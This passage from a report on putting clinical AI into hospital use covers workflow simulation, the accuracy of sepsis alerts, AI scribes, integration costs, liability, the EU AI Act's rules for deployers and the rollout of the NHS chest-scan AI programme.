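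Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, described the work behind each conversation as, for example, 21 steps, three people and seven handoffs over 48 hours, and asked whether staff could do it in practice. His team simulated 500 days in the hospital, including staff shortages and patients who went home too early. The results supported holding some conversations after discharge. Following up half of the discharged patients would achieve 75% of the possible benefit. Without the simulation, Stanford might have hired more inpatient staff for a worse return.

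Shah's group then released APLUS, free software for such simulations (Wornow and others, 2023). According to its documentation, APLUS ML, the user draws the workflow as a set of states, such as "alert appears" or "doctor orders test". Each simulated patient starts in the same state and moves on in fixed time steps, either by chance (the doctor reads 80% of alerts) or by a rule (the score is above 0.5). Patients share limited resources, such as a specialist's appointments, which run down with use and refill on a schedule. Each final state has a value, for example in years of healthy life, and the program adds these up.

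APLUS ML's *Tutorial (PAD)* describes the first use, which was screening for peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs. About half of patients have no symptoms, so doctors often miss it. Three models estimate the risk from the patient's record, with AUROCs of 0.96, 0.91 and 0.81. Patients they flag may get an ankle-brachial index test, which compares blood pressure in the ankle and the arm, and then see a specialist.

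The team compared two workflows after interviewing practitioners:

- In the nurse-driven workflow, a central team reviews all of the day's predictions and follows up as many patients as it has time for. It can take the highest scores first, or pick at random among patients above a threshold.
- In the doctor-driven workflow, an alert appears in the EHR during the patient's visit, and each doctor decides alone whether to act. Earlier studies found that doctors override up to 96% of alerts.

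The simulation ran for 500 days with about 35 patients a day, drawn from 4,452 real patients. The team varied how many patients the nurses could test, how likely doctors were to read an alert, and how many patients the specialist could see. It measured each model's benefit over doing nothing as a percentage of the benefit with no limits on staff or attention.

Patients can be lost at each step between an alert and a specialist appointment. With the tutorial's default settings, doctors read 80% of alerts and order the test for 95% of those patients, and 80% of the referred patients follow up. Of 100 flagged patients who need the specialist, 61 therefore seek an appointment. If doctors read only 4% of alerts, the number falls to 3, however good the model is. The specialist sees six patients a week, two a day on three days, while about 245 patients visit the clinic, and patients who wait 30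 days give up.

False alarms do less harm in this workflow than in a sepsis alert. The team assumed that only about 4% of people without the disease would get an abnormal ankle reading, so most false alarms would end with the test. Medicating a healthy person does as much harm as medicating someone with moderate disease does good, so the test is an important step to keep.

In the APLUS simulation, doctors ignore alerts at random, but real doctors probably ignore more alerts as false alarms increase. If so, the model would do worse at a low alert threshold than APLUS predicts.

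Stanford did take the artery tool forward, with APLUS as one part of the decision (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024, *Standing on FURM ground*). UC San Diego lists a randomised trial of AI screening for the disease at its own clinics, the veterans' hospital in San Diego and Stanford. Clinics will start using the tool at different, randomly assigned times, and the team chose 10 clinics per site partly to limit the number of alerts each provider receives. Other researchers plan to run APLUS before spending money on a tool. A 2026 protocol, *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, makes it the final stage of developing a model for an inherited connective tissue disorder.

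### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and this damage can cause blindness if it isn't treated. Thailand screens people with diabetes for the damage but has too few eye specialists. Nurses in local clinics photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures away for grading, and the results can take weeks to come back. Google developed a model that grades a photograph in minutes.

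*Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018) compared a deep-learning model with human graders in a nationwide screening programme. The model did well on stored images. The graders were more cautious about making a diagnosis, which may have led them to miss more disease but raise fewer false alarms. The paper called for studies of how the model would affect clinics' workflow and whether patients would follow its recommendations.

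In a study published in 2020, Google researchers watched nurses in Thai clinics before and after the clinics began using an AI system to grade eye photographs. The system rejected photographs that were too dark or blurred. This was a sensible precaution, but it caused trouble because many clinics had no room they could darken. Under the study's rules, a patient whose photograph was rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong in the picture. For some patients that meant a long journey and a day off work. Slow internet connections also delayed the images and lengthened the queue.

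The problem was that the clinics had no good way to act on an "ungradable" result, not that the model had become less accurate. Nurses had to explain to patients why a faster test had led to a referral. The researchers began to redesign the routine with local staff. A later study in the Thai programme, published in 2022, followed patients as they came in for screening and found the model about as accurate as retina specialists. Neither study randomised patients, so they can't show whether the system saved anyone's sight.

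### Epic's sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation that found the model was poor at distinguishing patients who would develop sepsis from those who wouldn't. Tests at other hospitals gave AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input.

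In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still ran the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version was better at every site and on every measure, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original.

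False alerts are still common. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases. At that setting, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. At Michigan, the model would newly flag about 50 patients a day, of whom about seven had sepsis. At 10 minutes each, checking them would take more than 8 hours a day. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases or get far more alerts.

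These figures count each patient once, but the model computes a new score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold, they found that staff would have had to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, showed how much it matters whether results are counted by patient or by prediction. They ran the second version of Epic's general sepsis model silently on 31,951 hospital stays at three hospitals near Boston, without adjusting it to local patients.

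| | Counting each stay once | Counting repeated predictions |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Flags that were right | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

The two columns describe the same model and the same patients. To count each stay once, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This leaves out false alerts from earlier in the stays of patients who later developed sepsis, although a nurse would have to answer those alerts in live use.

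Hospitals often silence repeat alerts for several hours to protect staff. Wong and colleagues recommend this and estimate that an 8-hour silence would greatly reduce the number of alerts, though the remaining ones would be no more accurate. Tuttle and colleagues found that an 8-hour silence lowered the model's AUROC to 0.53, barely better than chance, because an early false alert could suppress a later one just before sepsis began. This result probably overstates the danger, because a nurse who has answered one alert may watch the patient more closely during the silence, which the AUROC doesn't measure. A hospital could also end the silence early if the score rises sharply.

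None of these studies measured whether the alerts improved treatment. Wong and colleagues note that their study was not designed to test the effect on deaths, and it had no group of patients without alerts.

### Warning systems that clinicians acted on

Some warning systems seem to have done better than Epic's, and their teams put as much work into how clinicians would respond as into the score. TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), developed at Johns Hopkins University, asks a clinician to confirm or dismiss each sepsis alert in the EHR. A 2022 study found that patients whose clinician confirmed the alert within three hours were less likely to die than similar patients whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. The team adjusted for how ill patients were but did not randomise response times. Clinicians may respond fastest on calmer shifts, when patients get better care anyway.

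The two accounts of Duke's Sepsis Watch describe how the team designed it and how nurses used it, and neither is a randomised trial. The results on deaths already described for COMPOSER in San Diego also lacked a randomised control group. Wong and colleagues note that higher accuracy has been reported for all three systems than for Epic's second version, but each result comes from different hospitals and patients. Better accuracy and a better response may both have contributed.

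In a 2022 randomised trial of another warning system in an emergency department, warnings went to a pharmacist as well as to the treating clinician, and patients received antibiotics sooner. A pharmacist can act on the warning by preparing the drug while the doctor examines the patient.

Another randomised trial tested CONCERN, which predicts deterioration from how nurses record their observations, such as checking a patient more often than the routine requires. The trial assigned whole hospital units to use the system or not, and patients in units that used it died less often and went home earlier. Liu, a physician writing for the website JournalFeed, reports that the risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care was 25% higher with the system, and advises hospitals to increase intensive care capacity before adopting it. More transfers may be part of how the system saves lives, but a hospital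 whose intensive care unit is full would get the warnings and have no beds for the patients. Singh and colleagues' calculation includes this limit.

Alerts can also increase clinicians' work. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, found this effect in one study of a sepsis alert system and in another of software that marks findings on scans, but it rated the evidence on both kinds of tool as very uncertain.

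### Ambient documentation

Ambient documentation software, which drafts notes from recorded consultations, meets most of the conditions for fitting into a workflow, with little effort from the hospital. The draft arrives when the doctor would otherwise start typing. The added steps are getting the patient's agreement, starting the recording and checking the draft.

Most of the early evidence on AI scribes compared clinicians before and after they got the software. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians in six US health systems. After 30 days, the share of outpatient clinicians with burnout had fallen from 51.9% to 38.8%. The study had no control group, and clinicians who had just received a tool they wanted might have reported feeling better for a month regardless of its effect.

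Randomised trials have since found smaller effects. The meta-analysis describes one in which Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to DAX Copilot, Nabla or their usual way of writing notes. The physicians' ratings of their workload, on a scale that runs to 400, fell by 39.9 points with DAX Copilot and 31.7 with Nabla. Work exhaustion also fell. The physicians knew which group they were in, so enthusiasm may explain part of the improvement.

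*Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* summarises three randomised trials, one of which is probably the Lukac trial. In the first, at an academic centre, time spent on notes fell by about 9.5%, but doctors had to correct some clinically significant errors. In the second, clinics started using the software at different times, and clinicians became less exhausted and less disengaged. In the third, each clinician tried two products in turn, and both burnout and time spent on notes fell.

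A 9.5% saving is far below what the software can do in ideal conditions. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, primary care staff held simulated consultations. Writing notes took 36.3% of the consultation without the software and 11.2% with it, a reduction of 69%, even though staff had to review and edit the drafts. The consultations themselves were not significantly shorter. In practice, doctors use the software for only some of their visits, and some rewrite the draft to match their own style. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* notes that studies find the largest savings among heavy users, typically those who use it for at least 60% to 70% of their notes.

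The meta-analysis found a modest average saving in documentation time, but the uncertainty range included no saving and even an increase. It also found that burnout might not improve in a new setting, and that most of the research covered only two products, Abridge and DAX Copilot. Hospitals therefore have good reason to expect clinicians to find their work less tiring, but weaker reason to expect them to have enough free time for extra appointments.

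Nearly all of this evidence comes from outpatient clinics, where a doctor sees one patient at a time. An emergency physician moves between several patients, gets interrupted and may finish a note hours after the first conversation. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026) describe objective evidence from emergency departments as limited, partly because earlier studies were short and few doctors used the software. Their study followed a 13-month rollout at a busy academic emergency department and measured documentation time during shifts, but it was not randomised either.

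## Ownership, cost, contracts and approval

Even software that fits easily into a clinic's day, as note-drafting programs mostly do, cannot be used until managers decide who is responsible for it, who pays, and whether it is safe and lawful. A hospital might, for example, have a model that finds patients whose kidney disease is getting worse, so that specialists can see them sooner. Even if the model receives current data, did well on local patients, and sends its results to a clinic with free appointments, it can still fail to reach patients for reasons unrelated to how well it works.

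### The decisions a tool needs

The model needs a clinical owner, probably one of the kidney specialists, who decides what a high score should lead to and is accountable for the results. Without one, the ward doctors and the clinic may each assume that the other is arranging the referral. The model also needs a budget holder, because pilots often rely on research grants or vendors' free trials. When these end, a department has to budget for the yearly cost, or the hospital switches the model off. Finally, the software needs an owner, usually in the IT department, to arrange repairs and updates. Without one, a fault that would take an afternoon to fix, such as one caused by the laboratory renaming a blood test, can end the project.

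If the model comes from a company, the hospital needs a contract that sets the price, how quickly the vendor must repair faults, what it may do with patient data and how the hospital can leave. Privacy officers check that the law allows this use of the data, and security staff check where the data go and who could access them. Clinical safety approval covers the harm a wrong or missing score could do to a patient. In England, an NHS standard (DCB0160) makes a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, responsible for this work. Any of these people can refuse the model, and it can't be approved while one of their posts is vacant.

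The hospital also needs a rule for retiring the model. The rule should state who can switch the model off, what results would justify doing so and when the next review is due. Without such a rule, a poor tool continues to use money and analysts' time that a better one needs. A committee that doesn't know how the hospital would retire a tool also has good reason to reject it.

In Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25*, hospital technology leaders describe AI tools they dropped or delayed. City of Hope, a cancer centre in California, dropped commercial AI for improving clinical documentation because of security and privacy concerns, and built its own. Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio held back connectors for Copilot and ChatGPT until it could finish security work on its shared files. A folder that staff shared too widely can go unnoticed for years,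 but a language model with access can find it in seconds. FMOL Health in Louisiana found a billing tool far more complex to install than the vendor had said, and ended the contract before launch.

Ryan Smith, chief digital and information officer of Intermountain Health in Utah, says in *AI regrets?* (Becker's Hospital Review) that operational ownership has mattered more than technical sophistication.

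Approvals also take time even when everyone agrees. If five approvals take six weeks each, approving the kidney model takes 30 weeks if the offices work one after another and six weeks if they all start together. Most hospitals probably fall in between, because lawyers can't settle the data clauses until the security review is done. Contracts for chest-scan AI in England ran months late. Mount Sinai in New York has set up governance structures meant to streamline such decisions, according to *Health systems embed AI into enterprise strategy* in Becker's Hospital Review.

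Aaron Miri, chief digital officer of Baptist Health in Jacksonville, Florida, regrets that the organisation was too careful in areas where it had clear uses for AI. Mass General Brigham in Boston, however, does not regret stopping pilots that nobody was supervising.

### What it costs to integrate one model

Vendors and researchers often put the cost of integrating a single model at over $200,000. Ferrum Health, which sells a platform for running hospital AI, uses $202,000 in its sales material and credits Stanford University and the journal *NEJM Catalyst*. The figure probably goes back to one project at Duke University. Sendak, Balu and Schulman (2017) reported in *Barriers to Achieving Economies of Scale in Analysis of EHR Data* that Duke spent $217,138 to validate a tool and integrate it into the clinical workflow. The tool picks out patients with chronic kidney disease for referral to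 a specialist.

The estimate is nine years old and covers one tool at one well-funded academic centre. It is also unclear what the sum includes. *Machine Learning in Health Care*, a 2019 article from the same institution, rounds it to $220,000 and says it covers development as well as validation and integration. A hospital that buys a finished model doesn't pay separately for development, so its bill could be much lower.

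US consumer prices have risen by roughly a third since 2017, which would bring the Duke figure to about $290,000. But FHIR and AI coding agents have reduced some of the work, and a model sold by the EHR vendor is already largely connected to the EHR.

Sendak and colleagues were mainly concerned that each hospital system would have to repeat much of the development and validation. They estimated that, as a result, it would cost $38.8 million for all the multihospital systems in the United States to adopt the kidney tool. This is much less than the $28 billion that the government spent on getting hospitals and doctors to adopt EHRs, but it covers only one tool. A hundred similar tools would cost about $3.9 billion.

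Ferrum gives a newer figure of $44,250 per model, based on its own customers' data. It claims that its platform is eight times more efficient, after adjusting for the share of pilots that fail (52% without the platform and 15% with it). The platform may well save money, since models that share connections should cost less, as with PACS-AI in Canada. But for the eightfold claim, Ferrum compares its own figure with what is probably the old Duke estimate, and a hospital should check its own costs before budgeting with either.

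Integration is only one part of the cost, and often not the largest.

| Cost | What it pays for | When the hospital pays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Licence or subscription | Every month or year | $25 to $40 per user per month for widely available generative AI tools |
| Integration | Connections to the EHR or PACS, first local validation | Once, and again after a major system change | $217,138 for one tool at Duke (2017) |
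| Staff | Training, and time spent acting on the output | As long as the tool runs | About 3,000 nursing hours a year to check one sepsis model's alerts |
| Upkeep | Monitoring, retesting, repairs, new hardware | As long as the tool runs | About 75 hours for each repeat of a Stanford audit |

TechTarget's *The cost of AI in healthcare explained* gives a licence price that works out to $300,000 to $480,000 a year for 1,000 users, more than Duke's one-time spending.

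Checking alerts from the updated Epic sepsis model at Michigan takes nurses just over 8 hours a day. At an assumed $60 an hour, that costs about $180,000 a year, nearly as much as the Duke integration, and it continues with no end date. This cost may not appear in any hospital budget, because the work is done by nurses already on the payroll, who then have less time for other patients.

Nigam Shah of Stanford asked in Scientific American whether AI would be viable if running it improved care but raised the cost of care by 20%. The 20% figure was hypothetical.

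### When one department pays and another gains

Hospitals earn most of their money by treating patients, and insurers rarely pay extra when software helps. *Why AI is good for our health but may hurt our wallets* (2024) gives the example of note-drafting software, which hospitals license per user. Because the licence isn't medical care, it adds to the IT budget without bringing in new revenue.

The gains from AI software may go to a different department from the one that pays for it. Suppose a radiology department pays $100,000 a year for software that flags urgent scans, and the emergency department can then send patients home sooner, which is worth $250,000 a year. The hospital gains $150,000 a year overall, but the head of radiology has to keep within a budget, sees only the $100,000 cost, and turns the software down. Paying for the software from a central fund would solve this, as would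 an agreement that the emergency department pays part of the bill.

Sometimes the savings go to the insurer rather than the hospital. In the United States, if the kidney model delays a patient's need for dialysis, most of the saving goes to Medicare, the public insurer that covers most dialysis patients. The hospital pays for the software and the extra clinic appointments, and it gains financially only if its contract with the insurer lets it keep part of the saving.

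Saving staff time does not necessarily save money. If a program saves each of 60 nurses ten minutes a shift, the hospital can't employ fewer nurses, because no nurse has a whole shift free. The extra time may still improve care, and a hospital can reasonably pay for that, but a finance director won't find any savings in the accounts.

The largest gain from note-drafting software may be that fewer doctors leave. One contributor to Healthcare Innovation's *How Are CMIOs Assessing ROI of AI Projects?* argued that a tool that keeps a clinician in practice is a major win even if it doesn't quickly cut costs. Assuming that losing a doctor costs a hospital $500,000 in recruitment and lost income, preventing one departure every two years would cover licences of $250,000 a year. But a hospital can't identify which doctors would have left, so it would have to compare resignation rates between departments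 with and without the software. Resignations are rare enough that this could take years.

*AI ROI slower than promised, leaders say*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee a hospital's clinical software, see returns arriving more slowly than vendors promise and often in the form of clinicians' well-being. Deloitte surveyed 64 finance chiefs in 2026, half of them at insurers. Among those whose organisations used generative AI widely, 18% (about 5 of 28) reported mature ways of attributing financial results to it, compared with 31% (about 11 of 36) of those at an earlier stage. With so few respondents, this is at most a hint that organisations are spending on AI faster than they are learning to measure its financial results.

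At Baptist Health in Jacksonville, Miri requires every AI project to have a defined return, either money or a measured amount of clinicians' time. The rule is useful because a tool can qualify without its time savings being converted into dollars. But it disadvantages tools that mainly benefit patients, such as the kidney model, unless the hospital also counts better care as a return. Stanford makes financial projections, along with other checks, before it deploys a model.

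### Dependence on the EHR vendor

Hospitals increasingly ask whether their EHR vendor can do a job before they consider anyone else. Kevin Coloton, who runs the billing services company HURC, describes this in *Why hospitals and health systems are trimming vendors from their AI roster* (2026), published by HFMA, the US association for healthcare finance staff. He says many organisations call themselves "Epic-first" and view other vendors differently if Epic offers a function or plans to do so soon. Hospitals can therefore reject a working product because Epic plans to offer the same function.

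MUSC Health in South Carolina planned to use a smaller vendor's tool for handling denied insurance claims, but switched at the last moment to Epic's version, which had come out sooner. Mahaska Health, a one-hospital system in Iowa, stopped running separate AI pilots that Epic was likely to duplicate or that hadn't proved useful in daily care.

Waiting for the EHR vendor to add a function, rather than buying a separate tool, can make financial sense. Suppose a tool costs $217,000 to integrate and brings a net gain of $100,000 a year after licence and staff costs. The hospital recovers the integration cost after 26 months. If the EHR vendor adds the same function at no extra charge after 18 months and the hospital switches, the hospital loses $67,000.

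But if a hospital waits for its vendor and the vendor takes three years, patients go without the tool in the meantime. The vendor's version may also be worse. For example, Epic's first sepsis model was poor. Coloton says hospitals prefer the larger vendor when its product is "close to equivalent", but a hospital can only know whether it is by testing both tools on its own patients.

The more functions a hospital moves to its EHR vendor, the harder it is to change vendors. A hospital with ten tools from its EHR vendor loses all ten when it changes its EHR, whereas it could keep a separate sepsis tool by rebuilding the connection. It also has less power to negotiate over price, or to object when the vendor changes a model. Short contracts and shared platforms reduce the risk of buying from separate vendors, since the hospital can replace a single model without rebuilding the connections.

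Srulik Dvorsky, head of the healthcare technology company TailorMed, told HFMA that Epic may never take on many tasks. That is probably true, but Dvorsky and Coloton both run companies that sell to hospitals, and neither gave figures. McKinsey consultants quoted in the same article blame poor results on hospitals that add separate tools without rethinking the whole process, but consultants sell help with that rethinking.

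General-purpose language models can also make a specialist tool redundant. Before signing a large contract, Boston Children's Hospital now compares specialist vendors with platforms it already uses, such as OpenAI's. John Brownstein, its chief innovation officer, says the hospital asks whether it would be paying extra for something a general model already does well. As general models improve, fewer specialist text tools will be worth the extra cost. General models are less likely to replace a sepsis alert, because much of its value comes from the data feed and the nurses' response.

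### Tools that hospitals regret or refuse

*The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (Bruce, October 2026) reports that technology leaders, including those at Mass General Brigham and Reid Health in Indiana, still rule out some uses of AI. Such refusals are most likely for unsupervised clinical use. In a November 2025 survey released by the vendor Carta Healthcare, health system leaders considered unsupervised use risky and preferred AI that supports clinicians, according to *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI* (Becker's Hospital Review).

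*8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) reports on tools that hospitals were dropping because patients ignored them or Epic had made them redundant. Examples include Baptist Health's virtual navigator and the AI fall cameras at Renown Health in Nevada.

Baptist Health South Florida, a separate organisation from the Jacksonville one, had already described the problem with a navigator meant to direct patients to the right kind of care. Fewer than 100 patients a month used it, and in 90% of cases it suggested urgent or emergency care when something more suitable was available. These counts of users and errors gave the organisation good reason to drop it.

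John Muir Health in California kept its disappointing pilots. Some took longer than expected because of surprising results, low uptake or cost, but the vendors were still improving their products in response to feedback. Keeping them may prove right, since AI products improve quickly, but without a deadline for improvement, a hospital can go on paying for a weak tool for years.

Muhammad Siddiqui, Reid Health's chief information officer, says the organisation used to pursue ideas that sounded interesting before it had fully defined the problem. It now starts with the need and the desired outcome, which Siddiqui says makes it slower to begin but faster to get results.

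These accounts come from leaders chosen by a trade magazine, who were describing their own purchases with hindsight. Eight regretted tools can't show what share of purchases hospitals regret, and leaders have little reason to volunteer their most expensive mistakes. These leaders are also technology chiefs, who may care more about duplicate software than a ward nurse would. *Health systems invest billions in AI* (Dyrda, 2026) reports a different complaint from senior doctors and nurses, who think investment is outpacing strategic discipline.

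### Unclear liability

If the kidney model gives a low score to a patient who then loses kidney function, the patient might sue the doctor who relied on the score, the hospital that installed the model or the company that built it. Courts have decided few such cases, so a hospital's lawyers can't say with much confidence who would have to pay.

Doctors can be blamed whether they follow the software or override it. They may have to explain why they didn't notice an error in an output they followed, and if they override a correct output, the log shows that the software had warned them.

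Most of the delay probably occurs during contract negotiations. The hospital wants the vendor to cover claims caused by faults in its software, while the vendor wants a low cap on its liability. Neither can estimate the risk well, so their lawyers argue over wording and the launch is delayed. Clinical safety officers who must sign the approval may also ask for more evidence than the hospital has. Liability is among the most common barriers in the reviews that Gilbert and colleagues collected, but the counts don't show how much delay it causes.

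A clear rule about responsibility can reduce disputes without making an AI tool more useful. In British radiology, the radiologist remains responsible for the interpretation whatever the software marked. Radiologists therefore have good reason to check every image as carefully as before, which reduces the time the software can save.

EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to write into national law a revised Product Liability Directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient harmed by a defective program will be able to claim from its manufacturer without proving negligence, but will still have to show that the program was defective. The directive doesn't settle how a hospital and its doctors should share liability when they misuse a program that isn't defective.

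### What the EU AI Act requires of hospitals

The EU's AI Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority a deployer, so a hospital has duties under the Act even for tools it bought. The duties are heaviest for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a summary of the relevant article, deployers must:

- use the system according to its instructions, under the oversight of competent people
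- monitor how it works and manage the data they feed into it
- keep its logs for at least six months
- tell the provider and the authorities about risks and incidents
- tell staff and their representatives if they use it in the workplace.

Deployers also have to tell people when a system helps make decisions about them, and public authorities have to register their use of some systems.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products such as medical devices. The earlier date covers software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, which the Act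 lists as a stand-alone use. Diagnostic software that an independent body has to certify as a medical device normally falls under the later date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists late technical standards and late national arrangements for supervision among the reasons for the delay.

The postponement matters less for contracts than it seems to, because a hospital that signs a three-year contract in December 2026 will still be using the tool in late 2029, after both dates. The contract therefore needs to guarantee access to the logs, usable instructions and prompt notice of faults from the start. Otherwise the hospital will have to renegotiate once it depends on the tool.

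Some local rules may also have to change. University Hospital Bonn, for example, keeps its language model's logs for no more than 30 days. If it kept a high-risk triage tool's logs for the same period, it would not meet the six-month minimum unless data protection law required earlier deletion. The privacy officer and the software's owner would have to settle this before launch.

The oversight duty may be harder to meet because many physicians in Goerss and colleagues' study saw checking the software as someone else's job. The article on deployers does not exempt small hospitals, so a 60-bed hospital will need competent overseers just as a university hospital does.

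Other parts of the Act already apply. Most of its transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026, so a patient using a hospital chatbot should be able to tell that it is a machine. The duty on staff knowledge of AI also applies, but the July amendment weakened it. Hospitals previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. A hospital can meet this duty with regular training even if some staff still know too little, so its legal risk is lower but the clinical risk is unchanged.

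## The NHS chest-scan programme, 2023 to 2026

Most of the barriers described so far appeared together when England's National Health Service (NHS) tried to put AI into dozens of hospitals at once. In June 2023 NHS England, which runs the service nationally, announced the £21 million AI Diagnostic Fund for software that reads chest X-rays and chest CT scans. The money went to 66 of the country's 124 acute trusts, which run general hospitals, at an average of about £320,000 each. NHS England hoped to shorten reporting queues, relieve overstretched radiology staff and find lung cancer earlier.

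NHS England wanted the software in use by December 2023, six months after the announcement. UC San Diego had taken about that long just to prepare two emergency departments for its sepsis model. The first English trusts went live in April 2024, and 24 of the 66 were using the software by November, according to *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026). *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025), a journal article by the same team, reports that 43 were using it by June 2025.

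Rob Dale, who leads NHS England's work on AI diagnostics, says the Fund deliberately avoided small trials and aimed to build AI into everyday practice from the start. His account appears in Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026), an article written by the consultancy KPMG. Avoiding small trials reduced the risk that a tool would do well in one department and never spread, but it also meant that 66 trusts had to solve much the same problems at the same time.

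### How researchers followed the programme

The National Institute for Health and Care Research paid a team from University College London, the University of Cambridge and the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, to evaluate the Fund. In the first phase, during 2024, the team did 51 interviews, observed 57 meetings and other activities, such as a training session, and analysed 166 documents, including bid scores and safety assessments. It used the NASSS framework to plan the interviews and organise the findings.

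The trusts belonged to regional imaging networks, which help neighbouring hospitals share and standardise their scanning services. Ten networks took part in the evaluation, and the team studied three closely, with two trusts in each. The full report counts 11 networks in the programme and the journal article counts 12, perhaps because one joined late.

The evaluation probably understates the programme's problems. One network did not take part because it was having extensive difficulties and had no time for researchers. Only 17 of the interviews took place in trusts, and the team mostly spoke to people working directly on the project, who may have been more positive about it than their colleagues. The researchers interviewed no patients in this phase. Because the launches ran so late, few of the staff they met had used the software, so the findings from 2024 are much more informative about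 buying and installing AI than about using it.

### Choosing a supplier and signing the contract

Each network ran its own competition. A panel of radiologists, radiographers, IT specialists and others from the trusts wrote a specification, and companies that had already passed national checks on cybersecurity and medical device rules could bid. Sixteen companies bid, and each network received four to nine bids. Panels gave quality 40% to 80% of the marks and price 20% to 50%. Some also reserved 10% for social value, such as environmental benefits. The winners ranked first to third on quality but as low as seventh on price.

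Some panel members doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart. Companies sent so much technical paperwork that reviewers could easily miss an important detail, and they often drew diagrams that did not account for the local computer systems described in the specification. Interviewees thought a demonstration on the hospital's own imaging system would have helped.

Of the ten networks studied, six gave their contracts to one company, three chose another, and one was still deciding when the research ended. Losing bidders then contacted every network. Some only wanted feedback, but others alleged bias or made legal challenges. A consultant radiologist who led the work in one trust recalled that the competition was quick and that the challenges afterwards took the longest.

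The networks also had no authority to sign contracts on behalf of their trusts. In some networks, one trust signed a contract that the others adopted, while in other networks every trust signed separately. These arrangements delayed preparation by several weeks.

Ten competitions produced only two winners, so a single national purchase might have saved a great deal of work, and Ramsay and colleagues suggest that the NHS consider buying nationally. But if a sole national supplier failed, every trust would lose its software. One trust had to stop using its tool after the supplier went bankrupt, according to Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), an interview with three of the evaluators.

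The dates for the three networks the team studied closely show how much of the delay came before the contract and how much came after.

| | Contract signed | Trusts went live | Time from contract to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | November 2023 | December 2023 | 1 month |
| Network A | March 2024 | September to December 2024 | 6 to 9 months |
| Network B | May 2024 | July to December 2024 | 2 to 7 months |
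| Network C | September 2024 | January 2025 | 4 months |

The contracts were four, six and ten months late, but the programme would have missed its timetable even if they had been on time. NHS England had allowed about a month for preparation, and every trust in these networks took at least two. Network A signed first, but its trusts started later than the earliest ones in network B.

Slow preparation can also use up contract time. One network lead worried about the contract's two-year limit because the hospital had little staff time for the project. If the two years start at signing, a trust that needs nine months to prepare has only 15 months to use what it bought.

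### Safety and data approvals

After signing, every trust needed its own approvals for clinical safety and the use of patient data. Staff had to write instructions for using the AI in different circumstances and a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and how the trust will prevent it. Trusts used different templates, and many would not or could not accept a neighbour's forms, so staff wrote much of the same material again. Some approval committees met infrequently, so finished documents had to wait.

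One trust invited its clinical safety officer to a longer project meeting, where the group went through the hazard documents together. This made approval faster without removing any checks.

A consultant radiologist who led one network's work complained that the safety sign-off passed through many committees and changed nothing about the project. In another case, the review found a gap. The trust wanted only trained staff to use the AI, but its diagnostic system didn't control access for each person, so untrained staff could have seen the results. The trust decided to log who had completed the training. Staff recognised that a log would be much harder to manage in an emergency department, where more people use the system and staff change more often.

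The approval process therefore has some value, but repeating it in every trust adds much less. A hazard such as the software missing a small tumour is the same in every trust, so one expert assessment could cover it for all of them. Each trust would then need to assess only local differences, such as who has access and who reads the X-rays.

### Shared and separate image systems

One network had already bought a single PACS for all its hospitals, so its staff could design the connection once. They also set up common labels that put urgent X-rays at the top of the reading list. A radiologist there said a colleague had compared most such projects to skateboarding on gravel and this one to skateboarding on concrete.

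Most networks had PACS and radiology information systems from different companies. Staff and the AI supplier had to connect the AI software to each system and send test scans through it to check that results came back correctly. Some suppliers had never worked with NHS systems.

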